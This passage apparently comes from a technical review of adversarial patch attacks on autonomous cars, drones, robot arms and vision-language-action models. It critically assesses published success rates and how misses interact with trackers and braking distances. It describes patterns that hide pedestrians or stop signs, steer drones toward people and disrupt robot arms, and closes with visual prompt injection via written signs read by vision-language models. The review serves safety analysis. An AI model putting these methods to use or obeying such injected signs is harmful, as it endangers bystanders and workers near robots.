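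The researchers tested the pattern on detectors that combine the two cameras' images at different stages, and on a pair of YOLO11 detectors that process them separately. The average success rate was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% with real clothing. The researchers had full knowledge of these detectors when they computed the pattern, so it would probably succeed less often against an unfamiliar robot. The 71% rate still shows that a second camera is not an independent safeguard against someone who has planned for it. None of the thermal tests involved lidar or radar.

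### What a per-frame miss rate can show

The result of most physical tests is a single percentage, usually the share of frames in which the detector misses the person, as in *VFACamou*. If a control recording made under the same conditions contains few misses, a high miss rate with the pattern is good evidence that the pattern caused the additional misses.

The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. In their test of clothing for both kinds of camera, Zhu and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.6 and required a box to match the person's true outline closely. A person with a score of 0.55 therefore counts as hidden, as does a person whose box covers only the head and shoulders, though a robot might well brake for both.

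A large number of frames can make the evidence look stronger than it is. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames is 100 seconds of video. If they all show one person in one place, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the recording is closer to a single trial than to 3,000. The number of people, places and days tested is a better guide to whether the result will hold elsewhere.

The percentage also leaves out the order of the misses. Suppose two recordings of 100 frames each contain 80 misses. In the first, the detector finds the person in every fifth frame. In the second, it finds the person in the first 20 frames and then never again. If a tracker with a six-frame memory is already following the person, it keeps tracking them throughout the first recording, because no gap is longer than four frames. In the second, it drops them after six misses, and the warehouse robot travels another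 3.7 m before the recording ends.

The result changes if the person is new to the tracker, as when someone steps out from behind a shelf. A tracker that requires six consecutive detections before adding a person would never add the one in the first recording, but would add the one in the second recording after 0.2 seconds. Scattered misses that are harmless once the robot is tracking someone can therefore prevent it from starting to track a new person.

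Even a weak pattern could cause a significant delay this way. If a detector missed a person in 40% of frames, independently each time, it would need about 51 frames on average to get six detections in a row, or 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. The warehouse robot would travel about 2.6 m in those 1.7 seconds. Real misses tend to come in clusters, so the delay could be shorter or much longer. If researchers published the result and distance for every frame, engineers could run the sequence through their own tracker to find the delay for their robot.

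## Simulated drives in which the detector controls the vehicle

For their simulated drives with stop signs, Wang and colleagues filmed the printed signs with a phone from 45 m away down to 4 m. They divided that distance into nine bands and measured how often a detector found the sign in each. As the simulated car approached a sign, the software randomly deleted detections at the miss rate measured for the car's current distance.

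The rest of the system resembled a real one. A tracker followed the sign, a planner from Apollo chose the car's speed, and a controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, applied it. The car had no lidar or radar to check the camera against.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

The group first tested five combinations of attack and detector from earlier studies. The attacks' average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5% to 71%, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

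The 71% figure comes from a pattern tested on YOLOv2, but the pattern accounts for very little of it. It is an average over the nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 m, YOLOv2 couldn't find even a plain stop sign, so any pattern would have counted as a success there. The group's results for the plain sign, averaged the same way, give a miss rate of about 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points. All of that gain was within 10 m. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 found the patterned sign slightly more often than the plain one. The pattern tested on YOLOv5 had a larger effect, raising the average miss rate from 26% for the plain sign to 41%.

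A car that detects a plain sign too late will run it without any attack. Wang and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how often this happened. One of their tables reports no violations with plain signs at any speed. Another includes only conditions in which the car always stopped for a plain sign. It leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, which suggests that the car sometimes ran plain signs in those conditions. The finding that earlier patterns caused no violations is therefore best supported for YOLOv5 and for the lower speeds.

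In those conditions, the car stopped because the detector missed the sign mostly at longer distances. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to brake. One pattern made YOLOv3 miss the sign in 62% of frames between 20 and 25 m, but in only 10% between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had registered the sign while the car could still stop in time.

The group then redesigned the patterns to account for how the sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. At a steady speed, the car records more frames in which the sign looks small than frames in which it looks large. If a sign is 100 pixels wide at 10 m, it is 50 pixels wide at 20 m and 25 at 40 m. The car takes twice as long to get from 40 m to 20 m as from 20 m to 10 m, so it records twice as many frames with the sign between 25 and 50 pixels wide as between 50 and 100. The number of frames at a given width s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier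 researchers had given all sizes equal weight. Wang and colleagues weighted each size by how often it occurs in a drive, and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

The first change alone raised the violation rate from zero to an average of about 20%, the second alone to about 28%, and both together to about 70%. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the new pattern hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 m, and the car ran the sign in all ten runs. At 25 mph, the car could detect the sign from much closer and still stop. The same pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m, and the car stopped every time. A further version hid the sign in 42% of frames at that distance and caused one violation in ten runs.

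The result for the earlier patterns also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a separate test at 35 mph with YOLOv5, a car that braked at 6 m/s² still never ran a sign bearing an earlier pattern. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware.AI's. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from further away, and YOLOv5 detected even the plain sign in only about half of the frames at distances of 30 to 35 m. The group lists no runs with a plain sign at these settings, so the pattern may not have caused all of these violations.

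### How long the misses have to last

The simulated tracker used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's motion from noisy measurements, to keep tracking an object for up to R consecutive frames in which the detector missed it. If the detector misses a person with independent probability p in each frame, the chance that it misses them in R given consecutive frames is pᴿ. With p = 0.9, this is 53% for R = 6, Apollo's setting, and 1.5% for R = 40, a value Wang and colleagues took from a research tracker. Misses matter most in the R frames just before the last chance to brake, because if a gap ends earlier, the tracker has time to find the person again.

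A long memory also means the misses must begin far away. At 35 mph and 30 frames a second, a car covers about 3 m in six frames and 21 m in 40. If the car needs 20 m to brake, a tracker with R = 40 will drop the person before it has to start braking only if the detector misses them in every frame from about 41 m away.

A gap long enough for the tracker to lose the person can start at any frame. The average number of frames before the first gap of length R is (1 − pᴿ)/((1 − p)pᴿ). With p = 0.9, this is about nine frames (0.3 seconds) for R = 6 and about 670 frames (22 seconds) for R = 40. The car covers the 45 m in less than three seconds, so with the longer memory it would usually reach the person before such a gap occurred.

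The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a detector usually gives similar results for neighbouring frames because those frames are nearly identical. When the A4 print in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* hid its wearer, the detector missed 69 frames in a row. If a detector missed 90% of frames independently, the chance of it missing any given 69 consecutive frames would be about one in 1,400.

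Suppose the detector in the example still misses 90% of frames overall, but after a miss it has a 98% chance of missing the next frame. The chance of missing every frame in a given run of 40 then rises from 1.5% to about 41% (0.9 × 0.98³⁹). For a run of six frames, it rises from 53% to 81%.

Wang and colleagues' simulation shares this weakness because it drew each miss independently within a distance band, so it could understate or overstate a pattern's effect. The pattern that hid a sign from YOLOv3 in 10% of frames between 15 and 20 m had almost no chance of producing six misses in a row under independent draws. If the misses in the original video were clustered, a real tracker might have dropped the sign. But clustering can also help the vehicle, because detections then come in runs too, and a tracker that needs several in a row can add a new object sooner.

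### Simulated collisions with pedestrians

The group's pedestrian test used an adversarial T-shirt pattern from 2020 and a version redesigned in the same way as the stop signs. The researchers filmed a person, marked the corners of the chest area by hand and added the pattern digitally to each frame, so nobody wore a printed shirt. They then used the resulting miss rates in the simulator, with ten runs for each combination of detector and speed. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision, first for the original pattern and then for the redesigned one.

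| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2, then 5 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
| YOLOv3 | 0, then 5 | 5, then 10 | 8, then 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 0, then 7 | 1, then 8 | 6, then 9 |

In total, there were 42 collisions in 90 runs (about 47%) with the original pattern and 74 in 90 (about 82%) with the redesigned one. These averages depend heavily on the mix of conditions. Of the 42 collisions with the original pattern, 20 occurred with YOLOv2 at the two higher speeds. Without those runs, the original's rate falls to 31%.

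The results include no runs with an unpatterned shirt, so they don't show how many of the ten collisions in ten runs would have happened without the pattern. This is a serious gap because YOLOv2 couldn't detect a plain stop sign beyond 20 m, and a car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to brake. A person is larger than a stop sign, though, so YOLOv2 may have detected people from further away. The comparison between the two patterns is more reliable because both were tested against the same detectors at the same speeds.

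Many of the collisions probably happened because the tracker never added the person, rather than because it dropped them. With YOLOv5 and the original pattern, the miss rate between 20 and 25 m was only 37%, so the tracker was very unlikely to drop a person through six independent misses in a row. But Apollo's tracker adds an object only after four consecutive detections, and a car at 35 mph records about ten frames in that range at 30 frames a second. The chance of four detections in a row in ten frames is about 48%, and at greater distances the detector missed the person in most frames. A collision rate of about half would therefore be unsurprising, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian in six of ten runs.

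Between 10 and 20 m, the redesigned pattern hid the person from YOLOv5 in 62% to 75% of frames, compared with 17% to 37% for the original pattern. Within 10 m, none of the three detectors missed the person in more than 3% of frames. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to brake, so it would often detect the person just too late to stop.

A slow robot would have much more time. The warehouse robot in the earlier example needs about 1.6 m to stop, and its tracker would almost certainly have added the person by the time the robot was 4 m away. The robot would then have another 1.6 seconds before it had to brake. A tracker with a 60-frame memory would keep the person on its list for that long even if the detector missed them in every frame. With a six-frame memory, the outcome would depend on how well the detector worked within 4 m, where the group took no measurements. The pattern that caused the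 most car collisions is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an indoor robot.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles is unknown. They computed the patterns with full knowledge of each detector. They suggest that checking the camera against lidar could make the attacks harder without ruling them out.

### Shirts meant to stop a car

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues studied the opposite error, a needless stop, in a test where the driving software processed the simulated camera images directly. They removed the stop sign from a junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. SimLingo, a driving agent that interprets camera images with a language model, controlled the car. Of the 27 agents the researchers considered, only SimLingo met their requirements for obeying stop signs.

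The shirts carried a red camellia flower with a stop-sign pattern concealed in it. The researchers computed the pattern using YOLOv5, which falsely detected a stop sign in 33% of images with the patterned flower and under 1% with the unaltered flower. The patterned flower stopped the car when it was mounted on a pole in place of a real sign. It was too small to do so on a shirt, but the car stopped when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the flower was as big as a stop sign.

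They therefore split the image between two pedestrians, one standing slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the car's camera view. In the moving version, both walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. The table shows how many times out of ten the car stopped fully while SimLingo reported a stop sign.

| Shirts | One pedestrian, still or moving | Two standing still | Two moving |
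|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with the pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Ten runs of each kind are too few to show that the pattern worked better than the flower. If the two were equally effective, a difference at least as large as five against three would occur about 65% of the time. Five stops in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 50%, the group would have needed more than 90 runs of each kind.

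Other results also suggest that the pattern added little. When a shirt showed only the left half of the image, the car stopped three times in ten with either version of the flower. With only the right half, it stopped two times in ten with either version. When the moving pair wore the full image, SimLingo reported stop signs about equally often, 22 times per run with the pattern and 23 without it. So although the pattern fooled YOLOv5 far more often than the flower alone did, it had no clear advantage over the flower against SimLingo.

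The evidence that movement matters is somewhat stronger, because a difference as large as five stops against none would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking beside the car kept the image in view, so SimLingo received repeated cues to slow down before it reached the junction. They applied a significance test only to the counts of reported signs and pedestrians, not to the stops. That test overstates the evidence, because reports from neighbouring frames of the same run are not independent.

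SimLingo reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run when the moving pair wore plain shirts, 1.6 times with the patterned flower and 0.9 times with the unaltered flower. The pair stayed on the pavement, so the runs don't show whether the car would have braked if they had stepped into its path.

### Agents that drive directly from sensor data

An end-to-end driving agent uses a trained model to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. It does not have to keep a list of tracked objects, so the missed-frame calculation may not apply to it. An attacker can try to change the driving decision directly, without hiding a person from a detector.

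Wang, Kuang and colleagues attacked TransFuser, an agent designed to combine camera images with lidar, in *Driving into Danger* (2023). They put a computed pattern on the clothing of a stationary simulated pedestrian to try to make the car speed up until it hit the pedestrian. This is closer to the danger at issue here than a needless stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, who describe the attack without giving its collision rate, consider the set-up unrealistic because the pedestrian stands in the middle of the road, facing the car, and never moves. That objection is fair for ordinary traffic but has less force for a warehouse, where a worker may well stand still in an aisle facing a robot.

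Software outside the trained model can also override a bad decision. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patterns in a simulated CARLA town to attack three camera-based agents. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three. The group reports a random-noise patch for only one agent, and it had no effect.

Patterns designed to steer the car off course failed against the two agents whose steering the researchers analysed in detail. The patterns changed the path each model proposed, but a rule based on GPS, or the controller that turned the path into steering, corrected it. With the GPS rule switched off, the car left its lane under one agent but stayed on course under the other. These safeguards check whether the car is following its route, so a car that passes the check can still hit someone standing on that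 route.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tests attacks on newer planners using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The benchmark scores the path a planner proposes, but that path doesn't change the next recorded image, so this is not a full closed-loop test. On one drive, a fixed pattern raised one planner's collision rate from 17% to 33%. A random texture left every planner's collision rate unchanged, even though it had a 100% attack success rate against one of them by the study's own measure. Across all the drives tested, the collision rate was 38.4% with digital changes computed separately for each frame and 13.6% with the fixed pattern, the only one of the two that resembles something a person could print.

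Tests of agents with several sensors are still rare. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested TransFuser and InterFuser, which both combine cameras with lidar, but disturbed only the camera images and left the lidar data intact. They simulated blur from sound waves, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that made false objects appear. None of these is a pattern that someone could wear.

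The group reports that driving scores fell by up to 99%, but a low score doesn't always mean a dangerous drive. The score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. Under continuous severe interference, TransFuser scored 0.26 out of 100 with no violations, because it completed only 0.26% of the route, and a car that barely moves is unlikely to hit anyone.

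The penalties are more informative about pedestrians. Each pedestrian collision multiplies the penalty factor by 0.5, each collision with another vehicle by 0.6 and each red light the car runs by 0.7. When the researchers blurred every fourth frame, TransFuser's factor was 0.18, which matches one pedestrian collision and two vehicle collisions (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). InterFuser's was 0.35, which matches one pedestrian collision and one red light (0.5 × 0.7). Similar arithmetic implies that at least five of the 36 combinations of agent and disturbance included a pedestrian collision. Neither agent had any violations without a disturbance. Intact lidar data therefore did not always prevent pedestrian collisions when the camera images were wrong.

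The test is too small to give a collision rate. It used one 1,130 m route, and the results vary erratically. For instance, InterFuser's score rose from 74 to 100 with mild interference in every fourth frame. InterFuser generally lost less of its score than TransFuser did. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to a safety controller that limits the model's commands. The controller also made InterFuser drive slowly and stop unnecessarily, and in the undisturbed run InterFuser ran out of time after about three quarters of the route.

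## Experiments on robot arms, mobile robots and drones

The closed-loop tests described so far simulated both the vehicle and the person. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm*, Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) ran one on a real industrial arm with a real person in front of it, and in some trials the gripper closed on the person's hand. To their knowledge, they were the first to cause an incident with a person by attacking the object locations that a working system relied on.

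### An arm that gripped a hand

The arm was a UR10e from Universal Robots, set up to take a card from a visitor. The cycle started when a camera near the base detected a waving hand. A second camera on the gripper sent images to the detector YOLOv3, trained to recognise only cards. Another program received the coordinates of the card's centre. The arm followed the card while these coordinates kept changing, and the gripper closed once they had stayed the same for two seconds.

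The researchers stuck a printed patch on the card. They had computed it to lower the detector's scores for the card and raise those for the hand holding it, so that the program would receive the hand's position instead of the card's. This was a white-box attack, because they knew both the detector's parameters and the rules of the program that moves the arm. The program's two-second rule filters out errors that last only a few frames, much as a tracker does, so the patch had to keep the mistake steady while a person held the card.

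The group ran 40 trials. In 20 of them, the patch was designed to move the reported position onto the hand. The gripper hit the hand in five of these trials and closed in some other wrong place in the other 15, which is consistent with a true hit rate from about 9% to 49%. In the remaining 20 trials, the patch only had to produce a wrong position, and the group reports success in 90% of them. The paper defines success as hitting the hand, but the group seems to have counted any wrong grip here, so the 90% probably doesn't mean that the gripper hit a hand 18 times.

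The first kind of patch moved the reported position to the hand in seven of 30 test images (23%), about the same share as on the real arm. Printed patterns often do worse than digital ones, but this set-up favoured the attacker because the camera was always close to the card and the group had computed the patch from images with backgrounds like the real one. In some of the failed images, the detector didn't register the hand as an object, so there was no score for the patch to raise.

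The paper gives no count of handovers with a plain card or a randomly patterned one. A visitor's fingers are next to the card, so a few accidental contacts might happen even without an attack. But the group reports that the detector found the plain card with 99% confidence, so accidents are unlikely to explain all five hits.

The arm had 14 safety functions, including an emergency stop, a safeguard stop and a force limit, and the researchers relied on these when they used real hands. They concluded that such functions are not enough against deliberate attacks, but their trials only partly support this. Although the functions did not prevent contact, a force limit is meant to make contact less harmful, and the paper reports no injuries or contact forces. The paper also does not describe a scanner connected to the safeguard stop. A scanner that halted the arm whenever a hand came near would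 have made the handover impossible.

This experiment is good evidence that a printed patch can direct a real machine towards part of a person's body. It doesn't show that a patch can hide someone from a robot that would otherwise have stopped, because the detector had no category for people and the arm was supposed to reach towards a hand. The error was in the location of the target. A warehouse robot with an equivalent error would drive to the wrong shelf, and other software would determine whether it stopped for a person on the way. The group notes that a separate check for hands might have weakened the attack.

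### Learned obstacle avoidance

Some mobile robots and drones avoid obstacles with a single network that doesn't identify objects. DroNet, a publicly available example, predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision from a camera image. A drone that uses it can slow down as the probability rises. To make such a drone ignore a person, an attacker would have to keep the probability low while the person is ahead.

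*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier white-box attacks on DroNet that push its outputs as far as possible from the correct values. Hanfeld and colleagues object that the attacker has no control over the result and might even improve the drone's behaviour. This criticism is fair for steering, because an error to the left may take the drone safely around someone, but it is weaker for the collision probability. If a person is ahead and the correct value is close to 1, any large error must be towards 0, which is the dangerous direction. If the way is clear, the same attack causes a needless stop.

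These attacks are computed for one image at a time, so they are much harder to use than a printed pattern. An attacker would need to alter the camera's images as they arrived, and someone with that much access could probably interfere with the drone more directly. The description of the attacks includes changed predictions, but no person in the drone's path, protective stop or collision.

Researchers have also attacked obstacle avoidance on mobile robots, with and without knowledge of the model's internals (*White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots*).

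A patch can also disturb a robot's estimate of its own movement. Hanfeld and colleagues cite experiments, in simulation and with real equipment, in which patches at fixed positions caused large errors in a camera-based navigation system's estimate of the distance it had travelled. A robot with this problem may misjudge its position on its map. It could still detect a person in front of it if its obstacle avoidance doesn't depend on the map.

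### Drones that follow people

Unlike a warehouse robot, a drone that follows someone tracks that person as its target, so a vision error can make it leave them, follow something else or come too close.

Hanfeld and colleagues attacked PULP-Frontnet, a small network that runs on a palm-sized drone. From each image, it estimates a person's position in three dimensions and the direction they are facing. The drone uses this estimate to plan its flight and keep the person in the centre of its view. The network outputs a position for every image without first detecting whether a person is present, so there is no detection for a pattern to suppress.

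The researchers instead made it report a false position. They attached printed patches to a second drone and flew it in front of the first drone's camera. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, had used a single patch. The later work used several, each on a different side of the attacking drone, which could switch between them by turning. For each move, the attacking drone's software calculated which patch to show, and where in the first drone's view, so that the resulting false position would send the first drone as close as possible to where the attacker wanted it. The attacking drone then flew to the matching spot.

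The computed patches overrode the real person in the network's estimate, wherever that person stood in the image. In physical flights with two drones, the group used the patches to draw one drone away from the person it was supposed to follow, so it lost the person rather than colliding with them. The attack required full knowledge of the network and an attacking drone with access to both drones' positions. In the control loop the group describes, the network's estimate directly sets the drone's next position, with no protective stop in between.

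The same kind of error could cause a collision under other conditions. Suppose a drone is 1 m from a person and tries to keep that distance. If a patch makes the network estimate the distance as 3 m, the drone will fly 2 m forward and hit the person unless something else stops it. The flights did not include this case.

*FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack meant to bring a drone closer to the person it is following. That person is the attacker, who holds a patterned umbrella in front of their upper body and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracking software draw a smaller box around the attacker. Distant objects look smaller on camera, so a drone that judges distance by the size of the box will move closer.

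The width of a person in the image is proportional to 1/D, where D is the distance. If a simple drone of this kind normally keeps a distance D₀ and the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of its correct width, the drone will approach until the box is back to its usual width, at D = rD₀. A drone that usually stays 4 m away would come to 2 m if the box shrank to half its correct width, and to 1 m if it shrank to a quarter.

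The pattern has to keep working during the approach, as it fills more of the image. *FlyTrap* therefore models how the umbrella's appearance changes with distance when computing the pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues also accounted for this problem in their redesigned stop signs.

The drone in this attack follows the right person, but too closely. Whether it would hit them depends on how far the box can shrink and on whether the drone has a minimum distance or a separate obstacle sensor. The person at risk is the one holding the umbrella, who wants the drone to approach. To endanger somebody else, an attacker would have to get that person to hold the pattern.

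### Robots that turn images directly into movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Like the end-to-end driving agents discussed earlier, it may not keep a list of people that a pattern could remove someone from.

OpenVLA, an openly available model that many attack studies use, works in four stages. An image encoder converts the camera image into sets of numbers that describe its parts. A second component converts these into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the instruction, such as "pick up the book". The final stage produces seven numbers that tell the arm how to move and turn and whether to open or close its gripper, and none of them represents a person.

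The missed-frame calculation therefore doesn't apply, and an error affects the arm immediately. Errors can also build up, because each movement changes the next image. Some models plan several moves from one image, so misreading it can affect the whole series. FastWAM, for example, predicts 32 moves at a time.

A model of this kind could still learn to stop for people if its training included enough examples of arms waiting for someone to move away. That behaviour would be spread through the whole network, and an attacker might be able to disrupt it without knowing which parts produce it. If the training included no such examples, the robot might keep moving towards a person even without an attack, so a test has to establish first that the robot normally stops.

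Attacks on these models usually interfere with the link between the instruction and the image. For each word in the instruction, the language model gives some parts of the image more attention than others, so "book" should draw mainly on the area showing the book. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch computed to attract this attention wherever it appears in view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that moved attention away from the named objects and was also meant to bend the arm's path. The paper cautions that a shift in attention is only a proxy and doesn't prove why the model made a particular error.

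In the first simulated frame with their patch, the arm's intended direction usually changed by 30° to 60°. An arm that moves 10 cm at 45° to its proper course ends up almost 8 cm from where it should be. This could matter to somebody working beside the arm, though nobody was in these tests.

### Four studies of tabletop tasks

Lu and colleagues, Wang, Han and colleagues, and two other groups tested their patches on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks. One suite varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, and the fourth has longer tasks. An attack succeeds if the arm fails to finish its task.

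*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) placed the patch on the tabletop, beneath an object the arm had to handle. The table shows how often the arm completed its tasks in some of the black-box tests, averaged over the four suites. The control patch was an ordinary picture in Han and colleagues' tests and a random pattern in Liu and colleagues'.

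| Study | Model under attack | Attacker's access | No patch | Control patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all suites | A related model | 98% | Not reported | 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | π0 | A very different model | 92% | Not reported | 86% |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | The model's outputs | 77% | 61% | 14% |
| Han and colleagues | π0-FAST | The model's outputs | 86% | 79% | 0% |
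| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | A different model | 96% | 88% | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | π0 | A different model | 93% | 76% | 24% |

The control patches show that these models are sensitive to any unfamiliar object in view. An ordinary picture lowered OpenVLA's performance by 16 percentage points, and a random pattern lowered π0's by about 17. The computed patches lowered performance much more, so the particular pattern clearly matters.

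Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report different effects on π0, but they computed their patches on different models. Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA, whose design and training data differ from π0's, and their patch had little effect on π0. With one of the older patches in the same comparison, π0 had a success rate of 93.5%, slightly above its rate with no patch, so differences of a point or two are probably chance. Liu and colleagues used FastWAM, and their patch cut π0's success rate to 24%.

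Placement probably explains some of the gap. Lu and colleagues placed patches where they covered no objects, while Liu and colleagues put a 25 cm square directly beneath the object to be moved. In that position, even a random pattern disrupted π0 more than the computed patch did in the earlier study. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the earlier method's patch on FastWAM and put it beneath the object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. When Han and colleagues tried that method against the related model π0-FAST, the arm failed in 26% of runs, compared with 21% for an ordinary picture. A single transfer rate for a method is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the patch was placed and which model was used to compute it.

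### Why a patch might transfer between robot models

Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for transfer. They found that a simple linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's internal image features from those of another. Suppose a patch changes the features of the attacker's model by an amount Δz. If the linear relationship holds, the change Δg in the target model satisfies

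‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε.

The double bars stand for the size of a change. σ is the smallest factor by which the linear relationship can scale a change, and ε is a limit on how much the part not captured by that relationship can vary. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 2, a change of 10 in the first model guarantees a change of at least 3 in the second.

With σ at 0.1, however, the same calculation gives −1, which guarantees nothing. σ could easily be that small for features with thousands of dimensions, because it is set by the direction that carries over worst. The remaining 35% of the variation suggests that ε may not be small either. A change in features also may not change the robot's movement, let alone cause a collision. The argument gives a reason to expect some transfer between similar models, but the small effect on π0 shows that it doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

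Han and colleagues submitted images to the target model, looked at the movements it proposed, and adjusted the patch to bring those movements closer to the ones they wanted. They didn't need a related model or access to the target's internals. Their standard procedure used about 205,000 queries for each patch, which would take nearly six hours at ten queries a second. Someone who owned the same robot, or had a copy of its model, could do this in private, but a passer-by could not do it to a robot in a warehouse.

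The attack by Wang, Han and colleagues lies between these cases. It uses some information from inside the model, but only the first few dozen frames of the task. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 81% of the time on average when the attacker had seen 30 frames. That figure includes tasks the model would have failed anyway, and how often it fails without an attack is uncertain. In the same comparison, OpenVLA failed only 12% of the longer tasks with an older patch under one setting, although Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues both report that it fails about 46% of them with no patch.

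### Printed patches and real arms

Lu and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, describe some of their simulated results as "physical". Both groups computed the patches for these results using a model trained on images of real robots, but tested them on a simulated arm. Each of the four groups also tried printed patches on a real arm, in much smaller tests than the simulated ones.

Wang, Han and colleagues did the most careful physical test. A ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA had to put a bottle in a pot, or move a toy tiger from one bowl to another. They ran each task 50 times without a patch and 50 times with one mounted in the camera's view. Success fell from 72% to 12% on the first task and from 58% to 8% on the second. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. But the physical test had no blank or random print for comparison.

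Lu and colleagues tested a patch on a real arm, running three tasks three times each, and the arm failed every time. They had computed the patch without using that arm's model. With only nine runs, the arm's true success rate could still be as high as about a third. They also explain that a real arm can be harder to disrupt than a simulated one because its controller smooths the path, which can partly correct a few bad movements.

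Han and colleagues placed a printed patch in view of a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket, and the arm stopped moving. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. They also describe an arm moving forward when it should not have. The main text gives no number of trials for either effect. Liu and colleagues report that printed copies of their patches disrupted a real robot, but their main text gives no numbers.

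Freezing the Franka arm and driving it forward both count as failed tasks, but a person in its way would usually want it to freeze and could be hit if it moved forward. The main success rates in all four studies combine harmless failures, such as dropping a bottle, with movements that might be dangerous, so they can't be converted into an injury rate.

None of the four papers describes a person or a stand-in for one near the arm in its main text, and none mentions a protective stop. Such a stop would have affected the results only if something had entered the area it guarded.

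### What would have to carry over to a moving robot

None of these experiments placed a person or a dummy in front of a moving legged, humanoid or warehouse robot. The arm that hit a hand was reaching for something in that hand, and the small drone flew away from the person. The arms run by vision-language-action models were tested with no people present.

The tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that the patch's location would matter for a mobile robot too. In tasks with two objects, they moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The arm completed only ten of 300 tasks with one version of the patch and seven with another, but in about nine out of ten failed runs it still handled the first object correctly. At three other places on the table, the same patches had much less effect, and four of the five models still completed at least 73% of their tasks. The patch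 therefore interfered mainly with what the arm was doing close to it. A patch on a worker's chest might be far from whatever a mobile robot was attending to.

The size of the patch would also limit such an attack. In a white-box test on OpenVLA, Han and colleagues found only modest effects when the patch filled 1% of the image or less, but the arm failed in 77% of runs at 2% and in 99% at 5%. Lu and colleagues saw the same trend in a black-box test. The arm completed 80% of its tasks when the patch filled 3% of the image, but only 21% when it filled 10%.

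Suppose the warehouse robot in the earlier example has a camera with a view 60° wide and 45° high. An A4 sheet on a person's chest would fill about 0.4% of the image at 4 m and about 2.5% at 1.6 m, roughly the distance the robot needs to stop. If the thresholds for robot arms held for this robot, the sheet would start to have a strong effect only when the robot should already be braking. A patterned outfit with a visible area of 0.75 m² would fill about 5% of the image at 4 m, so it could have that effect before the robot needs to brake. The four groups tested flat patches on or around a table, and none tried patterned clothing.

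## Written signs that a robot reads as instructions

A written sign can affect a robot through its meaning, unlike a computed patch, which works through its arrangement of pixels. In a visual prompt injection, an attacker places text in a scene so that a vision-language model treats it as an instruction. The main danger for people nearby is that a robot detects a person but follows a sign telling it to proceed.

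An attacker can use a written sign without knowing the model's parameters. However, bystanders can read the sign too, and it can redirect a robot only if the robot's language model has some control over its movement.

### How text in a picture can act as a command

A vision-language model receives the words on a sign as part of the camera image, which doesn't show who wrote them or whether the robot should obey them.

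Ignoring all text would not be safe either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares three signs that tell a car to turn right. The first leads the car around a roadblock, which it would hit if it ignored all signs. The second has nothing to do with its route, and an attacker has put up the third to send it off a cliff.

Earlier attacks with text changed what a model recognised, while newer ones target its decision about what to do. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which a handwritten label made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify an object as whatever the label said. It also cites a benchmark in which such labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

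### The CHAI experiments

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on three systems controlled by vision-language models. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, one searched for a police car from the air, and one, DriveLM, drove a car. DriveLM takes images from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene and then names an action, such as braking or turning left.

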